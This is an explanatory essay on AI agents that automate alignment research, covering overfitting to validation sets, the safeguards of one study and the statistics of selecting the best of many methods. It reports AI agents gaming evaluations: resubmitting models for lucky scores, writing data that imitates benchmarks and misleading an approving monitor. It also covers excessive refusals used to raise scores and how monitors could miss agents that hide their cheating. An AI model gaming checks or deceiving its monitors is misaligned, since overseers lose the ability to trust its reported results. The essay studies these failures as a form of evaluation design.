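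Small validation sets become unreliable much faster with repeated use. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to estimate an AI model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent could check its methods against results from six models. As it tried 34 methods, the error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh, hidden model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

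Noisy evaluation can produce a similar gap. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, built a research agent that uses one hidden dataset to guide its search and another only for the final choice. They conclude that the "overfitting" earlier researchers reported was caused by noisy evaluation, not memorized data. In either case, the remedy is to measure the chosen method once on data that was not used to choose it.

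An overseer can also give agents less information about each score. Bertran and colleagues told some agents only whether a new model had beaten the best one so far. These agents did at least as well as agents that received exact scores. The restriction also lets an overseer calculate how misleading the results could be, because an agent could have seen only a limited number of yes-or-no sequences.

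Suppose an agent makes 50 submissions and sets a new best score seven times. The first submission always counts as a new best, so the other six could fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways. If *N* is the number of possible sequences, *n* the number of test examples and *δ* the accepted chance of being wrong, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at most

√(ln(2*N* ÷ *δ*) ÷ 2*n*).

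With 5,000 examples and a 5% risk spread over the seven best scores, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points for the first submission and 4.7 for the last. The margin only doubles because it grows with the logarithm of *N*. The guarantee fails if the agent can learn about the test data in some other way, and it would be much weaker if the agent could get unlimited exact scores, as the agents in the April study could.

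Bertran and colleagues also tested a check an overseer could run afterwards. A model summarizes the winning method in at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, and a fresh agent tries to rebuild the method from the summary and the training data. A summary that short can't contain much about thousands of particular test examples, so any gain that came from memorizing them should disappear. The check caught all the overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9% of those that were not overfitted. It probably would not have caught the mathematics shortcut from the April study, because "pick the most common answer" fits easily within 32 tokens.

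### The checks in the August study

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used many more safeguards in the August study. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small open models, mostly one kind at a time. Five agents worked on each for up to 48 hours and shared their findings. Each proposed method went through the same steps:

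1. The agent writes a short paper that explains the method, the data and why the method should work. The paper contains no results, and the system freezes it before the agent has any.
2. An AI monitor reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy answers from a more capable model. Another monitor rejects the method if the code differs materially from the paper. If the agent edits the code after approval, it needs approval again.
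3. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submits it to a separate program for scoring. The agent knows which three to five benchmarks count, but never sees their test questions.
4. The program disqualifies the model if its mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions has clearly dropped.

The researchers kept one more benchmark for each behavior completely hidden from the agents. Its data belonged to a separate user account, where the agents could not read it, and the benchmark did not count toward their scores.

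Each method's score is the geometric mean of the shares of the safety gap it closes on each benchmark. The gap is the distance between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Using the geometric mean makes it hard to succeed by exploiting a single benchmark. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 60% but would score zero.

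The agents made progress on all ten behaviors:

| Behavior | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
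| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

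For all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then tested selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted.

They also used Petri, an automated audit in which an auditor model invents awkward situations for the model under test and a judge model rates the tested model's worst behavior. The agents' methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge, so its blind spots could affect both the situations and the ratings.

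Some of the checks were weaker than they sound. The test of general ability could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten reported methods lowered the model's score on the instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A method may therefore have made a model safer partly by making it less useful.

A method can also pass a hidden benchmark and still fail to generalize. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues let a team work on prompt injection with only one scored benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the hidden one, so it would have passed the main study's test of generalization. But on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the team had never used, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). This failure would have shown up in the main study, which scored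 those two benchmarks together with the first.

A model can also score well by refusing to help, so the researchers added a check for excessive refusals in longer runs on two larger models. For one of these models, the top submission scored 48 but refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed all the checks scored 21.6.

### Why the best of 150 looks too good

Chen and colleagues point out that each winner is the best of roughly 150 methods, which biases its score upward. To see how much, suppose that all 150 methods are equally good and that their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise. A single score has a 99.534% chance of being less than 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The chance that all 150 scores stay below that level is

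0.99534¹⁵⁰ ≈ 50%.

Half the time, the best method scores more than 2.6 standard deviations above the mean through luck alone. Its average score is about the same, at 2.64 standard deviations.

The benchmarks in the study had about 200 questions on average. If a model gets half of them right, the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

The best of 150 equally accurate methods would therefore score about 59% when its true accuracy is 50%. Averaging four such benchmarks would halve the noise and reduce the apparent gain to about 4.6 points, roughly a tenth of the gap between 50% and a perfect score. This is only a rough guide, because the study uses a geometric mean and methods tested on the same questions share some of their noise. Luck of that size could explain very little of the 82% for deception, but it might explain a noticeable part of the 26%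 for sycophancy.

The inflation disappears on fresh data, where the winner is no more likely to be lucky than any other method, so the result on the hidden benchmarks matters more than the percentages in the table. If none of the ten winning methods had a real effect, the chance that all of them would beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark would be about 1 in 1,000.

Selection also affects the comparison between agents and people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors the researchers had worked on. In its summary, Anthropic highlights that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and the humans 20%. But the agents' figure is for their best methods, averaged over several runs, while the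 humans' figure averages all six of their ideas for deception. The best human idea came much closer, and according to Anthropic the agents' best method did 20% better than it.

If the ideas differ in quality, the best of 150 will also usually be better than the best of six, not just luckier. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a fair contest.

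A further test suggests that the top method on the leaderboard made models little safer than a mid-ranked one did. For two behaviors, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard and scored the results from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations, such as a limit to how safe these small models can become, but their data can't distinguish between them. An overseer should be wary of pursuing the last few points on a benchmark without checking that they also improve results on other tests.

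### Cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods

After the runs, another AI monitor read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%:

| Kind of cheating | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score | 26 |
| Making training data that imitated a benchmark | 10 |
| Misleading the monitor that approved methods | 8 |

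Some attempts involved more than one kind. None became a reported method, and only one reached the top three for its behavior, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found. If the monitor missed half of the cheating, the true rate would be 4.9%. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which also did the final review of flagged cases, so the reviewer may have shared the agents' blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation or hide its selective reporting. The low rate is therefore encouraging about these agents, but it is little evidence of how well the monitor would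 catch agents that were better at hiding their cheating.

### Preregistration and blind analysis

The frozen papers resemble preregistration, in which scientists record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results. Readers can then tell a planned test from one chosen because it came out well. In the August study, an agent couldn't invent a new rationale for a method once it had seen the method's score.

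Unlike a preregistered hypothesis, which makes a prediction that can fail, the agents' papers explained why a method might work without predicting how well it would. The agents also wrote each new paper after seeing the scores of earlier methods. Even with 150 papers frozen, the best result is still selected from 150 attempts. The papers mainly help an overseer by listing every scored method, so the overseer knows how many attempts to allow for.

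*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) came closer to ordinary preregistration. It compared Claude with OpenAI's Codex on software for analyzing recordings of Quran recitation. Before the agents started, the experimenters set aside 107 of the 258 recordings for testing and fixed three hypotheses. One was that Codex's results would drop much more than Claude's on the test recordings. The experimenters then scored the final programs themselves, so neither agent could choose which test result to report.

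In a related practice called blind analysis, physicists hide the answer from themselves until they have decided how to calculate it. This protects against Einstein and de Haas's mistake of stopping once the result looked right. In the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measured the magnetism of a particle called the muon, two people outside the team set a clock to a secret frequency. Without knowing the frequency, the team could not convert its measurements into a final value. It could study the data and correct errors, but could not see whether a correction brought the value closer to the theoretical prediction.

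The hidden benchmarks kept the August agents blind in much the same way, because an agent couldn't tell whether a change to its method would help on them. The agents in the April study saw the result after every attempt, so their analysis was not blind.

The researchers in the August study looked at the hidden results once before they had finished choosing, to pick among the leading methods for the audits and the larger models. If three equally good methods compete, choosing this way inflates the winner's hidden score by about 0.85 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat Petri, which they did not use for selection, as the real test.

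Petri didn't have that role in another of their experiments, because the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and picked the best of more than 50 attempts. That attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The result shows that an agent can quickly improve an advanced model's audit score, but researchers would need a test that the agent hadn't optimized for to show that the model became equally safe in other respects.

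### Errors that nobody notices

All of these checks depend on a meaningful score. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that much of alignment research has no such score. They examine the plan to have each generation of AI agents help establish that the next one is safe, and argue that it could go catastrophically wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

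The plan ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely a new model is to be secretly pursuing goals of its own. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean giving the model a chance to do serious harm and seeing what happened. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how well it predicts the model's behavior in the real world. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning a task that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

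On such tasks, they expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than people's. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that judges miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested.

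The assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound, because studies that share an assumption can all miss the same problem. An overseer who treats such studies as independent will be far too confident.

Scientists in other fields also make errors of judgment, but later experiments usually expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because a company might deploy a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error. The disagreement is probably mainly about how harmful and visible early mistakes will be. People can learn from mild, visible mistakes, as they do in other fields, but if the first serious mistake is catastrophic, the assessment has to be right the first time.

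Chen and colleagues reply that automating work on failures that have public benchmarks is comparatively safe, because the test of a fix is a benchmark result rather than a fallible person's judgment. They don't claim to have refuted Bowkis and colleagues, and they say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

The reply is right that a benchmark gives a persuasive but wrong argument fewer chances to succeed. It somewhat overstates how objective the scoring is, since AI models grade some of the benchmarks. People also have to choose the benchmarks and decide whether a better score means a safer model. The prompt-injection method that passed its hidden test but failed two others shows how easily that judgment could go wrong.

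### Which kind of research the studies automated

In the 2025 essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear numerical measure | Reducing a model's rate of sycophancy |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes formal proof | Finding out why a training method works |
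| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Judging an overall plan for safe superintelligence |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He is more worried about conceptual research, where experts can disagree for a long time and no result settles the matter. But he thinks automated experiments could help there too, for example by testing ways for people to supervise work they can't easily judge.

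By this division, the agents in both Anthropic studies did "number go up" research, in which they received a measure and looked for ways to improve it. The human researchers did most of the normal science, such as deciding whether a shortcut counted as a solution and choosing where to test a method next. They did not ask the agents to judge whether a model was safe to deploy. Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that such a judgment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

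The studies therefore support Anthropic's claim about measurable failures, and the August study supports it much better than the April one. They barely test the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, because researchers can't report errors that everyone missed. The unexpected cheating in April fits their prediction that agents will make errors people don't anticipate, but the researchers caught it.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that would test their argument more directly. In one, an agent hides errors in a collection of research papers, and the experimenters count how many the reviewers find. In another, agents work on research problems that people have already solved, but too recently for the answers to be in the agents' training data. In both cases somebody knows the right answer, so an overseer could measure how often a persuasive but false conclusion gets through.
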